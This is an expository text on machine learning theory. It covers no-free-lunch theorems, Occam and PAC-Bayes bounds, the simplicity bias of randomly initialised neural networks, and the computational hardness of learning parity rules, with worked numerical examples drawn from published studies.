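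The weights don't have to be equal. If a learner gives a prior a weight of 1/1,000 and that prior turns out to be the right one, the penalty is about ten bits. The learner can therefore include a thousand priors, each suited to a different kind of problem, with fewer than 140 extra examples. The guarantee covers only the priors the learner included, so it would not help if the truth came from a list of random tables that nobody had thought of.

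### How much the language matters

The *invariance theorem* limits how much the choice of programming language can affect description lengths. Suppose A and B are general programming languages, and an interpreter for B written in A takes c bits. Placing this interpreter in front of any B program gives an A program with the same output. The shortest A program for any object is therefore at most c bits longer than the shortest B program, and c doesn't depend on the object.

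The difference is at most c ln 2/ε examples, or about 14c at ε = 0.05. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, estimate that the constants in one of their bounds, which are also lengths of short programs, are around 100 to 500 bits for a natural choice of machine. If c is in that range, using the wrong language could add up to 1,400 to 6,900 examples. This hardly matters for a rule of 100,000 bits, which needs about 1.4 million examples anyway. For a 40-bit rule, the addition is two to eleven times the 647 examples that the bound gives in the right language.

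According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), changing the universal machine changes the bound on Solomonoff's total prediction error only by a constant. That constant stops mattering over a long enough sequence, so the predictor eventually succeeds even if the choice of machine is terrible.

But "eventually" can be very late. *The Relativity of Induction* (2020) warns that the invariance theorem has an "adversarial corollary", which the trick with the favourite rule can illustrate. An adversary can choose as the favourite a process that matches the truth for the first million steps and then departs from it. The language is still universal, so the theorem still applies, but the learner will follow the favourite for a million steps and be badly wrong on the next one. For a sequence of any finite length, some universal language makes the learner fail at the end.

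Two learners can disagree about the next symbol even when the constant is small. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, stresses that the theorem is about the probabilities of whole sequences, not the next symbol. If two learners' probabilities for a sequence differ by a factor of at most 2^100, the average factor per symbol is at most 2 after 100 symbols and 1.007 after 10,000. On any particular symbol, one of them may still be almost certain of a 0 and the other of a 1.

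Sterkenburg adds that changing the universal machine gives the same family of predictors as keeping all the hypotheses and changing their weights, as long as a program can compute the weights. Any computable preference among hypotheses is therefore a preference for simplicity on some machine. The predictors are reliable because they give every computable hypothesis some weight, and Sterkenburg doubts that Occam's razor adds anything to this explanation.

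Any prior can serve as a code that describes a rule of weight π in about log2(1/π) bits, as an earlier section explained. If a program can compute the prior, that program followed by the rule's code describes the rule in the general language. The rule's shortest description is therefore longer than log2(1/π) bits by at most about the length of the program. This gives a complexity prior over all programs an advantage, because its description lengths are close to those of every computable prior at once, exceeding them by at most about the number of bits needed to write that prior down.

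This penalty is small for Shalizi's primes, because a formula is enough to specify them. For the list of random tables it is about a billion bits, far too many for the hedge to be useful. Detailed knowledge of a subject can also take many bits to write down, and a learner that has it can need far fewer samples than one that starts from a general language. Nobody can compute the prior over all programs, so a practical learner hedges only across the priors its designers can list or search.

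### Are real problems simple?

Another reply to the no-free-lunch theorems is that targets in the real world are not chosen at random. Lattimore and Hutter point out that under a uniform distribution, even after a thousand years of blue skies, a green sky tomorrow would be as likely as a blue one. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) call the assumption behind the theorems absurd for any real situation.

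Lattimore and Hutter show that the tie depends on this assumption by drawing the targets from a complexity prior instead. They prove that some learner then has an average error below 1/2, provided the set of inputs is very large and all but a fixed number of them have labels. The constant rule "always 1" keeps a fixed share of the prior however many inputs there are, so a learner can gain by predicting 1 whenever it has seen only 1s. They call the result extremely weak because it doesn't say how far below 1/2 the error is. They also warn that a non-uniform distribution is not enough to break the tie, since all learners also tie under some other symmetrical distributions.

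Their second result is about a learner that picks the simplest rule that fits. If it trains on m inputs chosen at random from a much larger, easily described set, its error on the rest is at most about 2K/m, where K is the complexity of the target. For K = 100 and m = 10,000, this is 2%. The formula leaves out machine-dependent constants, and if two of them are 500 bits each, the bound rises to 12%. The bound can fail if the inputs aren't chosen at random. For example, if the target is the first bit of a four-bit string and the learner sees only the eight strings that start with 0, the simplest rule is "always 0", which is wrong on the other eight.

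These are theorems, so they can't show what real data are like. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, tried to measure how compressible real data are. Using the standard compression program bzip2, they reduced a collection of Amazon reviews to 393 MB, including the decompression program. After random shuffling, the same collection compressed only to 837 MB. A collection of recorded speech compressed to 8.36 GB, and to 9.69 GB after shuffling. If the reviews had been drawn uniformly at random, the probability of compressing them this far would be below 10^(−1,292,913,987).

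That exponent can be large even when the data barely compress. Compressing a file by only 1,000 bits is enough to rule out uniform randomness with odds of about 10^300 to 1, but a long file that shrinks by that much is still nearly incompressible. Learning also depends on the rule that links inputs to labels, which may be complicated even if the inputs are regular.

In a second set of tests, Goldblum and colleagues trained small neural networks on images and on tables of data, and used each network's predictions to encode the labels. For most of the data sets, the encoded labels, the compressed network and its code together took up much less space than the plain list of labels. They then rearranged tables on subjects such as airline delays into the pixels of an image and trained a network designed for pictures on them. The network still predicted well, and a bound based on its compressed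 size was close to its actual test error. A preference built for pictures thus also worked on data with no spatial structure.

They also proved their own no-free-lunch theorem, which links learning to compression. If the labels are random, no classifier with a short description can do much better than guessing. For example, with a million random yes/no labels, a classifier that takes 10,000 bits to describe can reduce the average loss by only about 1%. Learning a rule from a large sample therefore requires labels that can be compressed.

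This is good evidence that many real problems are far from random, but weaker evidence for any particular description language. People also decide which data to collect and which problems to turn into data sets, and *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) suggests that some of the regularity may come from this collecting and organising. The evidence also doesn't settle the philosophical dispute. Wolpert asked what justifies believing, before any experience, that real problems aren't uniformly distributed. He never claimed that they are, and past data sets can't answer his question without assuming that future ones will resemble them.

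### Preferring simplicity without assuming a simple world

Peter Grünwald, a statistician who works on MDL, avoids this problem by treating the preference as a strategy, which can be clever or stupid but not true or false. A learner that favours some hypotheses gains a lot if it is *lucky*, meaning that the data suit its preference, and loses little if it isn't, so it doesn't have to believe that it will be lucky.

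Sterkenburg applies this idea to *structural risk minimization*, which divides a large class of rules into a sequence of smaller classes and picks the rule with the smallest sum of training error and a penalty that grows with the VC dimension of the rule's class. In one example there are 100 nested classes with VC dimensions from 1 to 100. With δ = 0.05, the guarantee for a learner that ignores the division depends on 100 + ln(1/0.05), or 103. If the best rule first appears in the 25th class, the figure with the division is 25 + ln 100 + ln(1/0.05), or 32.6, so the learner needs under a third as many examples for the same guarantee. If the best rule first appears in the last class, the figure is 107.6, and the learner needs 4.5% more examples. The division improves the guarantee when the best rule first appears in any of the first 95 classes.

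These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that the learner that divides the class needs fewer examples. Sterkenburg also objects that people divide up a class when the guarantee for the whole class is too weak to be useful, so it is little comfort that the guarantee in the unlucky case is only slightly worse than that.

Sterkenburg answers that the learner can usually notice when it is unlucky. For small classes, the training error is a reliable guide to the real error, so there is good reason to trust a rule from a small class with a low training error. If the method picks a rule with a high training error or one from a very large class, the choice of classes was probably poor and should be revised.

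The argument for simplicity then has two premises, that anyone who wants guarantees of this kind for a very rich class of rules must trade some fit for simplicity, and that these guarantees are worth having. Neither assumes that the world is simple. Sterkenburg concedes that the first premise is not fully proved. He shows that a learner that only minimizes training error can't have such a guarantee for a class of infinite VC dimension, but this doesn't rule out every other method that makes no such trade. Cross-validation, which chooses between rules by testing them on data held back from training, is a possible exception.

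"Simple" here describes a class of rules, not a single rule. The VC dimension has an advantage over description length, because renaming or recoding the rules doesn't change it. It can also differ sharply from the number of parameters. For example, the rules that label a point by the sign of sin(αx) have one parameter, α, but an infinite VC dimension.

Sterkenburg's argument is compatible with Shalizi's objection. A set of 1,024 random tables has a VC dimension of at most 10, since it can't label 11 inputs in all 2,048 possible ways. The class is simple even though each table is complicated. Sterkenburg's argument justifies starting with small classes, but it doesn't determine which rules should be in them. That choice still has to come from knowledge of the problem or from luck.

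Kevin Kelly, a philosopher of science, defends simplicity in another way, as the route to the truth with the fewest changes of mind. Suppose a sequence begins with 1s and may or may not switch permanently to 0s. A learner that answers "no switch" until it sees a 0 changes its mind at most once. A learner that predicts a switch after seeing only 1s must eventually change its answer to "no switch" if the 1s continue, or it would never find the truth when no switch comes. A 0 may then appear and force it to change its mind again. In the worst case it changes its mind more often than the first learner, whatever weights anyone puts on the hypotheses.

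The argument also helps with a problem from the previous section, where an MDL learner with 1,024 equally long descriptions could make 1,023 mistakes in a row by always predicting that a switch was about to happen. Kelly's rule would break the ties in favour of "no switch".

Critics question whether Kelly's definition of simplicity matches what scientists mean by it. In the example, "no switch" counts as simpler not because it has a shorter description, but because later data can always overturn it in favour of a switch, while a switch that has already happened can't be undone. The argument is also about how often the learner changes its mind. Since a switch may come at any time, the argument puts no limit on how many observations the learner needs to reach the truth. It therefore supports trying simple hypotheses first, but not the claim that simple truths take fewer samples to learn.

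### A different razor for models that fit everything

Neural networks pose a problem for the argument from structural risk minimization. In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues randomly relabelled a standard set of training pictures, and common networks still learned the labels almost perfectly, so these networks can fit a very rich class of functions. Yet the same networks also fit the real labels almost perfectly and then predict the labels of new pictures well, even without the usual techniques for trading fit for simplicity. Researchers call this *benign interpolation*.

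Guarantees that training error is close to real error can't explain why a network that fits noisy labels still predicts well. If noise flips 10% of the labels at random, no rule can have a real error below 10%. A network that fits every training label has zero training error, so the gap between the two errors is at least 10 percentage points however many examples there are.

Many researchers therefore appeal to a different kind of simplicity. They propose that, of the many functions that fit the training data perfectly, training tends to settle on a simple one, for example one that is smooth, has small weights or has low Kolmogorov complexity. Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that networks may have such a preference, but object to calling it Occam's razor as if that explained why it works. In the classical theory, a theorem connects the size of a class of functions to how reliably training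 error predicts error on new data. The new explanation is about the simplicity of individual functions, which depends on the language used to describe them, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for it.

The Occam bound limits the error of a single rule by its description length, but it holds for any prior, so it gives a strong guarantee only when the chosen prior favours a rule that fits. Sterkenburg and colleagues make this point about recent bounds based on compressing trained networks. The bounds are valid, but they are tight only because the networks that fit real data are compressible, which is a fact about the data.

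They consider three explanations for why the preference works. The first is that the world is simple, which they think is too sweeping to explain much. The second is that people produce data sets with simple patterns in them. The third looks for reasons in each field separately. Robert Batterman and James Woodward, for instance, argue that natural images have statistical regularities that deep networks are well suited to find. Damien Teney and colleagues report that a common type of network has a preference for simplicity that is close to ideal for classifying images but not for learning from tables.

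The last finding is compatible with the result of Goldblum and colleagues, whose image network did well on tables, though the two seem at odds. A preference can beat chance by a wide margin without being the best one available. The theorems don't settle whether networks really prefer simple functions, or whether that preference lets them learn simple targets from fewer examples, so both questions have to be tested by experiment.

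## Do neural networks learn simple rules from fewer examples?

In small experiments, neural networks learn simple rules much better than complicated ones from the same number of examples. Weakening a network's bias towards simple functions makes it worse at learning the simple rules. Much of this bias exists before training, because random weights produce simple functions far more often than choosing functions at random would. Gradient descent adds a further advantage, which is largest when examples are scarce. For large networks the evidence is less direct and the mathematical guarantees are looser.

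### Random weights favour simple functions

A neural network passes its input through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the layer below by adjustable weights, adds them up, and applies a fixed curve to the sum. The weights determine which function the network computes. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, call this link the *parameter-function map*. Many weight settings usually give the same function. If we draw the weights at random, as programmers do before training, each function has some probability of coming up. These probabilities form a prior over functions, even though nobody designed one.

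This prior over functions can be very uneven even if every weight setting is equally likely. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with random bit strings, similar to the random programs used to define Solomonoff's mixture. Suppose a computer reads a random string of 1,000 bits only up to the first end marker. If a rule takes 40 bits including the marker, the other 960 can be anything, so short rules come up far more often than long ones.

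If a unit in a network has output weights of zero, its input weights don't affect what the network computes. These input weights correspond to the unread bits. A function that needs only a few units leaves more weights free, so more weight settings compute it.

Simple functions have an advantage because more weight settings produce them, although no single setting is favored. All strings of 1,000 bits are equally likely, so a learner that looked for the most probable string would have no reason to prefer one that encodes a short rule. Drawing strings at random until one fits does favor short rules, because more strings encode each of them.

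Valle Pérez and colleagues measured the prior of a network with seven yes/no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one yes/no output. There are 128 inputs, so there are 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, possible functions, and this network can compute nearly all of them. They drew random weights up to ten billion times and counted how often each function appeared. The r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(88.7r), which would give the most common function 1.1% of draws. If the formula holds for every rank, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. Ten billion draws can't confirm this for functions with probabilities much below 10^(−10).

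### Measuring the complexity of a function

To test whether the common functions are also simple, Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote each function as a string of its 128 outputs, with the inputs in binary order, and computed the string's *Lempel-Ziv complexity*, which comes from a method for compressing files. The algorithm reads the string from left to right and divides it into words, starting a new word whenever the current stretch no longer matches anything earlier in the string. The complexity is the number of words, averaged over reading the string forwards and backwards, times 7, the base-2 logarithm of the string's length. A constant string has complexity 7 by definition.

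For example, the rule "copy the last input" gives the string 0101…, and "copy the first input" gives 64 zeros followed by 64 ones. Each string splits into three words, so both rules have a complexity of 21. A string of coin tosses splits into many short words, so its complexity is much higher.

Lempel-Ziv complexity is a computable stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity. It depends on the order of the inputs. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) note that it also exaggerates the differences between very complex strings. But Valle Pérez and colleagues found that all the functions that came up often had low complexity, and other measures, such as the size of the smallest logical formula for the function, gave similar results.

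Part of this pattern follows from the previous section's point that if a short program can compute a prior, the rules that are probable under it can't have very long descriptions. Here the program is short because it only has to build the network, go through the weight settings and count how often each function appears. A function that needs a long description therefore can't be common. Valle Pérez and colleagues give the upper limit on the probability of a function of complexity K as 2^(−aK + b), where the constants a and b allow for the measure of complexity being approximate.

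The bound is only an upper limit on a function's probability, so a simple function may still be rare. With five inputs, the rule "answer 1 if the last two inputs are equal" gives the output 1001 repeated eight times. Mingard and colleagues never found this function in 100 million random draws. A network's prior is thus like a complexity prior based on a different language, in which some rules that are short in English are long.

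### How strong the bias must be

A bias towards simple functions can be enormous and still be too weak, because complex functions are so much more numerous. The number of functions with complexity K grows about as fast as 2^K. Suppose a learner gives each of them a weight proportional to 2^(−αK), where α measures the strength of the bias. Together they then have a weight proportional to

2^K × 2^(−αK) = 2^((1−α)K).

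If α is 1, the two exponentials cancel and every level of complexity gets the same total weight. If α is 0.9, the total weight doubles with every ten bits of added complexity. In that case, among functions with 128 outputs, those within ten bits of the maximum complexity have about half of the prior weight.

We can estimate how many examples this takes. Suppose there are 2^K functions of each complexity K from 0 to 127, and a wrong function fits each example with probability 1/2. After n examples, the wrong functions that still fit have about 2^(−n) of the original total weight. A true rule of complexity K has weight 2^(−αK), so it has at least as much weight as all of them combined once 2^(−αK) is at least as large as what remains.

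| Strength of bias α | Examples for a 20-bit rule | Examples for a 120-bit rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 127 |
| 0.9 | 35 | 125 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 125 |
| 0 (no bias) | 128 | 128 |

The estimate is rough, since some wrong functions are nearly right and take more examples to rule out. But it predicts that a learner trained on 64 of the 128 inputs should find a 20-bit rule if its bias is strong, but not if its bias is half as strong. For a 120-bit rule, the strength of the bias should hardly matter, because every learner needs nearly all of the labels.

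A bias stronger than α = 1 has the opposite problem, as complex functions then become hard to find even when they are true.

### Weakening the bias on purpose

The sampling experiments don't show whether the bias makes networks predict well, since some other property could be responsible. Testing this requires changing the bias and measuring how well the networks then predict. The most common type of unit, the ReLU, outputs its sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Changing the bias is difficult in ReLU networks because the spread of their random weights barely affects their prior.

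*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (final version January 2025) avoids this problem by using units with an S-shaped curve called tanh. If the initial weights of a deep tanh network have a wide spread, small differences between two inputs grow from layer to layer, a state that physicists call chaotic. Random networks in this state produce complex functions more often. Mingard and colleagues prove that the prior becomes uniform in the limit of infinite depth, infinite width and unlimited spread of weights.

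The networks in the main experiment had seven yes/no inputs and ten layers of 40 units. The researchers drew the initial weights from a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 1 for a strong bias toward simple functions or 8 for a weak one. For each of several target functions of varying complexity, they trained networks from 1,000 random starting points on 64 of the 128 possible inputs. They trained each network until it got all 64 right, then tested it on the other 64. For comparison, they included an unbiased learner that picks uniformly at random from the 2^64 functions that fit the training data.

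The unbiased learner did no better than chance on any target. On simple targets, the strongly biased networks made significantly fewer errors than the weakly biased ones. The gap narrowed as targets became more complex, and on very complex targets both kinds of network did about as poorly as the unbiased learner. The no-free-lunch theorems imply that all three perform equally well when averaged over every possible target, most of which are complex.

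As the bias would suggest, strongly biased networks usually learned functions simpler than the target, while weakly biased networks usually learned functions more complex than the target, even though both kinds fitted all 64 examples.

Even in the weakly biased networks, the simplest functions were an estimated 10^25 times as probable as the average function. But there are so many more complex functions than simple ones that random weights still mostly produced complex ones. In the strongly biased networks, the two effects roughly cancelled, and random weights produced functions of all complexities about equally often.

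### Is the prior really the cause?

Besides changing the prior, a wide spread of initial weights could make gradient descent work badly, in which case the higher error would provide little evidence about simplicity.

One reason to doubt this explanation is that Mingard and colleagues could predict the results without using any information about the training process. For each level of complexity, they calculated how likely the functions closest to the target were to fit the training data. They multiplied this by the prior probability of that level, which they had measured using networks with random weights. The product was a good predictor of the complexity of the functions that trained networks learned. This worked for both strengths of bias and for different targets and training set sizes.

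Another test, this time with 100 training inputs, excluded every function above a complexity limit. Each learner's error was lowest when the limit equaled the target's complexity. As the limit rose further, the unbiased learner's error grew in proportion to it. The strongly biased network's error hardly changed, because the network rarely learned complex functions anyway.

The same pattern appeared with pictures. The researchers trained networks on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and on 5,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10. Widening the spread of the initial weights increased the error on new images. When they made 25% or 50% of the digit labels wrong, which makes the target more complex, the strongly biased networks lost much of their lead. The researchers couldn't calculate the prior and fit of every function for these larger networks, so the link to simplicity here is inferred from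 their similarity to the smaller ones.

These experiments mostly compare errors at a fixed number of examples. They don't measure how many examples each network needs to reach a given error, but a learner with a lower error from the same 64 examples will normally need fewer to reach the same error level.

### Guessing weights until they fit

Buzaglo and colleagues use the prior to bound the number of examples needed. They study a *guess-and-check* learner, which draws random weights until the network fits every training example.

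Let p be the probability that a random draw computes the target function. The learner needs 1/p draws on average to find the target, and it stops earlier if another function happens to fit. We can treat the draws as a list of candidates made before the data arrive, so the union bound applies to the list. With a failure probability of δ/2 for the target being missing from the list and δ/2 for a bad function fitting all the data, a list of about (1/p) ln(2/δ) candidates is long enough. For p = 2^(−40), ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, this gives about 694 examples. Buzaglo and colleagues state a slightly looser and simpler condition:

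n ≥ (ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)) / ε.

This gives 872 examples, compared with 647 in the Occam bound for an MDL learner and a 40-bit rule. So a learner that picks a random function that fits the data has almost as good a guarantee as one that picks the shortest. Nearly all the functions that fit are accurate. With 2,000 examples, the same theory implies that, with high probability over the training data, a random network that fits the data has at most about a 1 in 85,000 chance of an error of 5% or more.

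Guess-and-check is only practical for tiny problems, because if each draw succeeds with probability p = 2^(−40), finding a solution can take about a trillion draws. It is still useful as a model of what the prior alone can do.

### Targets that a narrow network can compute

To apply the formula to an actual network, we need to know p. Buzaglo and colleagues find a lower limit for p when a narrower network of the same depth, the *teacher*, could compute the target. The learner's network, the *student*, has many more units. They assume that each weight takes one of a fixed number of equally likely values, including zero.

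Suppose there are 100 inputs, the teacher has one hidden layer of five units and the student has one of 1,000, and each weight can take four values. The student has 102,001 weights, including the constants that each unit adds to its sum. A random student certainly computes the target if three conditions hold:

- Its first five hidden units have the same 505 input weights and constants as the teacher's units.
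- Its output unit has the same constant as the teacher's, and the same weights for these five units.
- Its output weights for the other 995 hidden units are all zero.

These conditions fix 505 + 6 + 995 = 1,506 weights, and the remaining 100,495 can have any value. So p is at least 4^(−1,506), and ln(1/p) is at most 2,088. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, about 42,000 examples are enough. If we ignore the fact that most weights are free and count every possible student network instead, the bound is 2.8 million examples.

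Each extra hidden unit gives the student 102 more weights but adds only one condition, which raises the bound by only about 28 examples. This is one way a network can have far more weights than training examples and still learn a simple target.

The teacher has 511 weights, and a learner that knew its width would need at most about 14,000 examples. The student's larger size therefore increases the number of examples it needs. This increase is steeper in deeper networks, where each teacher unit must have zero weights on all the superfluous units in the layer below. It is smaller if every unit has a scaling factor, as units in many practical networks do, because setting that one factor to zero switches off the whole unit.

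Nobody knows the size of the teacher for real data, so Buzaglo and colleagues work backwards from the test errors that networks reach on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. ResNet18, a common image network, has an error of about 30%. For the bound to match this, a teacher would have to compute the labels with an eighth of ResNet18's channels (groups of units that share weights) in each layer, or about 241,000 weights. For the larger ResNet50, which has an error of 25%, the teacher would have to use a twentieth of the channels, or about 159,000 weights. These sizes are not absurdly small, but Buzaglo and colleagues can't check whether such teachers exist. Even if they do, standard training might fail to find them.

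### Is it the architecture or gradient descent?

People train networks with gradient descent rather than by guessing weights, but according to the *volume hypothesis*, which Chiang and colleagues proposed in 2022, the difference matters little. Among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that predict new data well would occupy a much larger volume than those that predict it badly, so almost any search would end up at one of the good ones. (The learning coefficient from an earlier section describes a similar volume around the true solution.) The rival view is that gradient descent is biased toward unusually good settings.

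Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, argue that volume in weight space can't be the basic explanation, because whether a weight setting predicts well depends on the target. If the labels of new images were random, no region of weight space would predict them. On their account, simple functions take up a large volume, which helps only when the target is also simple.

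Earlier results conflicted. In 2024, Peleg and Hein used guess-and-check to find networks that fit up to 32 images from two classes, and these predicted worse than networks trained by gradient descent. A 2026 study with a different method and much more data found that the typical network that fits the training data often does as well as a trained one, or better. Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the difference, so they tested training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images.

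Plain guessing is infeasible at these sizes, because a network that labelled 600 images at random from ten classes would get them all right with probability 10^(−600). Pakman and colleagues therefore used the *Wang-Landau algorithm* from statistical physics to estimate how many weight settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. They restricted every weight to +1 or −1, which makes the number of settings finite.

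The algorithm moves through the weight settings by flipping a few weights at a time. It keeps an estimate of the count for each combination of accuracies and raises that estimate at every visit. It always accepts a move to a combination with a lower estimated count. If the estimated count is higher, it accepts with a probability equal to the current combination's estimated count divided by the new one's. Rare combinations get about as many visits as common ones, and the estimates are reliable once the visits are evenly spread. The longest run took 645 hours.

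For training sets that the network fits perfectly, the counts peak sharply at one test accuracy, so a random fitting network will almost certainly have an accuracy close to that peak. The table compares the peak accuracy with the accuracy of trained networks, for the smallest of three network designs, which has about 76,000 weights. Fashion-MNIST consists of pictures of clothing. Full gradient descent uses all training images at every step, while stochastic gradient descent uses a small batch of them.

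| Images | Training set size | Random fitting network | Full gradient descent | Stochastic gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

Guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy, and a random network that fits 600 digits achieves most of a trained network's improvement over that. But for all three designs and both image collections, networks trained by gradient descent on 300 images were more accurate than random networks that fitted 600, so random sampling needed more than twice as many examples to reach the same accuracy.

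Gradient descent's lead over random sampling shrank in every case when the training set grew from 30 to 300 images. The trend is less clear between 300 and 600 images. Full gradient descent's lead shrank in five of the six combinations of design and image collection, but stochastic gradient descent's lead shrank in only three, and some of these changes are smaller than the variation between training runs. The experiment therefore supports the idea that gradient descent matters most when data are scarce, but it doesn't show whether the lead would disappear with thousands of images. The results also may not carry over to ordinary networks, whose weights can take many values.

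Mingard and colleagues found closer agreement between gradient descent and random sampling. In their seven-input networks, the two methods arrived at nearly the same functions with nearly the same probabilities. Mingard and colleagues distinguish between why networks with so many weights predict well at all and how to make a good network better. They offer simplicity bias as an answer to only the first question and accept that gradient descent may have useful biases of its own. Pakman and colleagues' results fit this distinction, although with 30 images gradient descent contributed too much to count as a refinement.

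The narrow-teacher theorem doesn't settle the dispute, because it covers only random sampling. It does imply that, with enough data, networks that fit the training data but predict badly are exponentially rare. A training method could therefore predict badly only if it were biased towards those networks.

### How tight the guarantees are

The prior also gives a numerical guarantee for networks trained on real data. In an Occam bound, the prior weight of the learned function determines the guarantee. The *PAC-Bayes* bound uses P(U) instead, the total prior probability of all functions that fit the training set. Valle Pérez and colleagues apply it to a learner that picks among those functions in proportion to their prior weight. With probability at least 1 − δ, its average error ε on new data after m examples satisfies

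−ln(1 − ε) ≤ (ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ)) / (m − 1).

The bound on error gets tighter as P(U), the probability that random weights produce the correct labels, increases. If a network's prior treated 10,000 yes/no labels as coin tosses, P(U) would be 2^(−10,000) and the bound would be slightly above 50%, which is no better than guessing.

Valle Pérez and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 images, with the ten classes merged into two. One network had four convolutional layers, a standard design for images. On MNIST its error was 2.3% and the upper bound on the error was 13.4%. On Fashion-MNIST the error was 7.1% and the bound 17.5%, and on CIFAR-10 the error was 32.0% and the bound 48.5%. A simpler network had similar errors, but its bound on CIFAR-10 was 51.8%, above the 50% error expected from random guessing.

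The MNIST figure means that the prior compresses the 10,000 labels to about 2,000 bits. It barely compresses the CIFAR-10 labels, yet the trained network predicts much better than chance. The bounds rank the three image datasets correctly and, like the actual errors, rise as the researchers replace more labels with random ones.

These bounds assume that gradient descent samples the fitting functions roughly in proportion to their prior probability, and they approximate P(U) with a formula for infinitely wide networks. They also depend on the assumed spread of the network's weights. When Valle Pérez and colleagues used the much smaller spread they measured in trained networks, the bounds rose above 50%.

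A *compression bound* applies the Occam bound to the trained network, using the length of its compressed description, so it needs no assumptions about gradient descent. Buzaglo and colleagues point out that this requires the learned network to be compressible, whereas their theorem only requires that some small network could compute the target.

Large networks need extreme compression before such a bound becomes useful. ResNet18 has about 11.7 million weights, which take 23.4 million bits at two bits per weight. With ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, the Occam bound on the error is 12.7, which is meaningless because no error rate can exceed 1. To guarantee an error below 30%, the description would have to shrink to about 554,000 bits, or 0.05 bits per weight, even if the network fitted every training image. Goldblum and colleagues found the bound to be close to the test error for smaller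 networks.

The requirement is even stricter for language models. They can't predict every next word, so the noisy-label bound applies, with its square-root penalty. Words in the same text are not independent, so the simplest version of the argument counts only one randomly chosen word per text. A model with 7 billion weights at four bits each would then need about 3.9 trillion texts to bring the penalty down to 5 percentage points. To reach the same penalty with a billion texts, the model would need a description of about 7 million bits, or a thousandth of a bit per weight.

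## Why can a short rule still be hard to learn?

The Occam bound limits how many examples a learner needs, but not how much computing time. It applies to a learner that returns the shortest rule that fits the data, however long that rule takes to find. Trying programs one by one takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the true program. Gradient descent avoids this search, but for some short rules it needs far more examples than the bound gives, or never finds the rule.

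### Trying every program

A learner can find the shortest program that fits a set of examples by running programs on the training inputs, from shortest to longest, and stopping at the first that gets every label right. It has to cut off each run after a fixed number of steps, because some programs never finish. In *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2026) work out how much computation this takes for programs of ten characters. (ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, means choosing the hypothesis with the fewest errors on the data.) With 128 ASCII characters, there are 128^10 possible strings, or about 1.2 × 10^21. A computer that tested a billion of them per second would need about 37,000 years.

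A ten-character program takes only 70 bits, so the Occam bound guarantees at most 5% error with 99% confidence from about 1,060 examples. Each additional character adds about 97 examples but multiplies the number of candidate programs by 128. Useful programs are also longer. A compact Python program for the ten-position parity rule takes about 100 characters, and there are more than 10^200 strings of that length.

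A narrower language makes the search much shorter. There are only 1.7 × 10^13 ten-position parity rules on 100-bit inputs, so a computer testing a billion rules per second could check them all in about five hours. With twenty positions, there are 5.4 × 10^20 rules and the search takes 17,000 years. But if the input bits are fair coin tosses, 51 examples are enough to identify a ten-position rule with 99% confidence, and only 76 are enough for a twenty-position rule.

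For some families of rules, a learner can avoid the search. We can represent a parity rule by 100 unknowns, each equal to 1 if its position matters and 0 if it doesn't. The label is the sum of the unknowns at the positions where the input has a 1, in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, so each labelled example gives a linear equation. About 107 random examples determine all the unknowns with more than 99% probability, and a computer can solve the equations in roughly a million elementary steps. This takes twice as many examples as the exhaustive search but only a fraction of a second.

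The algebra relies on correct labels. If noise flips 10% of them, only about one in 38,000 batches of 100 examples contains no errors. The learner can still succeed by solving batch after batch and checking each solution on other examples. With 1,000-bit inputs, it would need a batch of 1,000 correct examples, which comes up about once in 6 × 10^45 tries. Better algorithms exist, but nobody knows one that is fast for long inputs, and *Trapped by simplicity* (Peters, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes learning parities with noise as intractable.

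### What a gradient reveals about a parity

Gradient descent changes each weight according to its gradient, which measures how the average error on a batch of examples would respond to a small change in that weight. The gradient is an average, over the batch, of a quantity that depends on the input x and the label y. If the labels are written as +1 and −1, this quantity is the sum of a part that ignores the label and a part of the form y × g(x). Only the second part depends on the rule, and its average is the correlation between the rule and the function g.

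When the inputs are coin tosses, any two different parity rules agree on half of them and disagree on the other half, so their correlation is zero. Uncorrelated rules behave like perpendicular directions in space, and by Pythagoras's theorem the squared components of an arrow along perpendicular directions can't add up to more than its squared length. So if a function g takes values between −1 and 1, the squares of its correlations with all the parity rules sum to at most 1, and g can't be strongly correlated with many of them at once.

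There are 1.73 × 10^13 ten-position rules, so the typical correlation of g with one of them is at most about 2.4 × 10^(−7). An average over n examples fluctuates by about 1/√n. For a batch of 1,000, that is about 0.03, more than 100,000 times the size of the correlation. The network also can't improve step by step, because a rule with nine of the ten positions right is no better than guessing.

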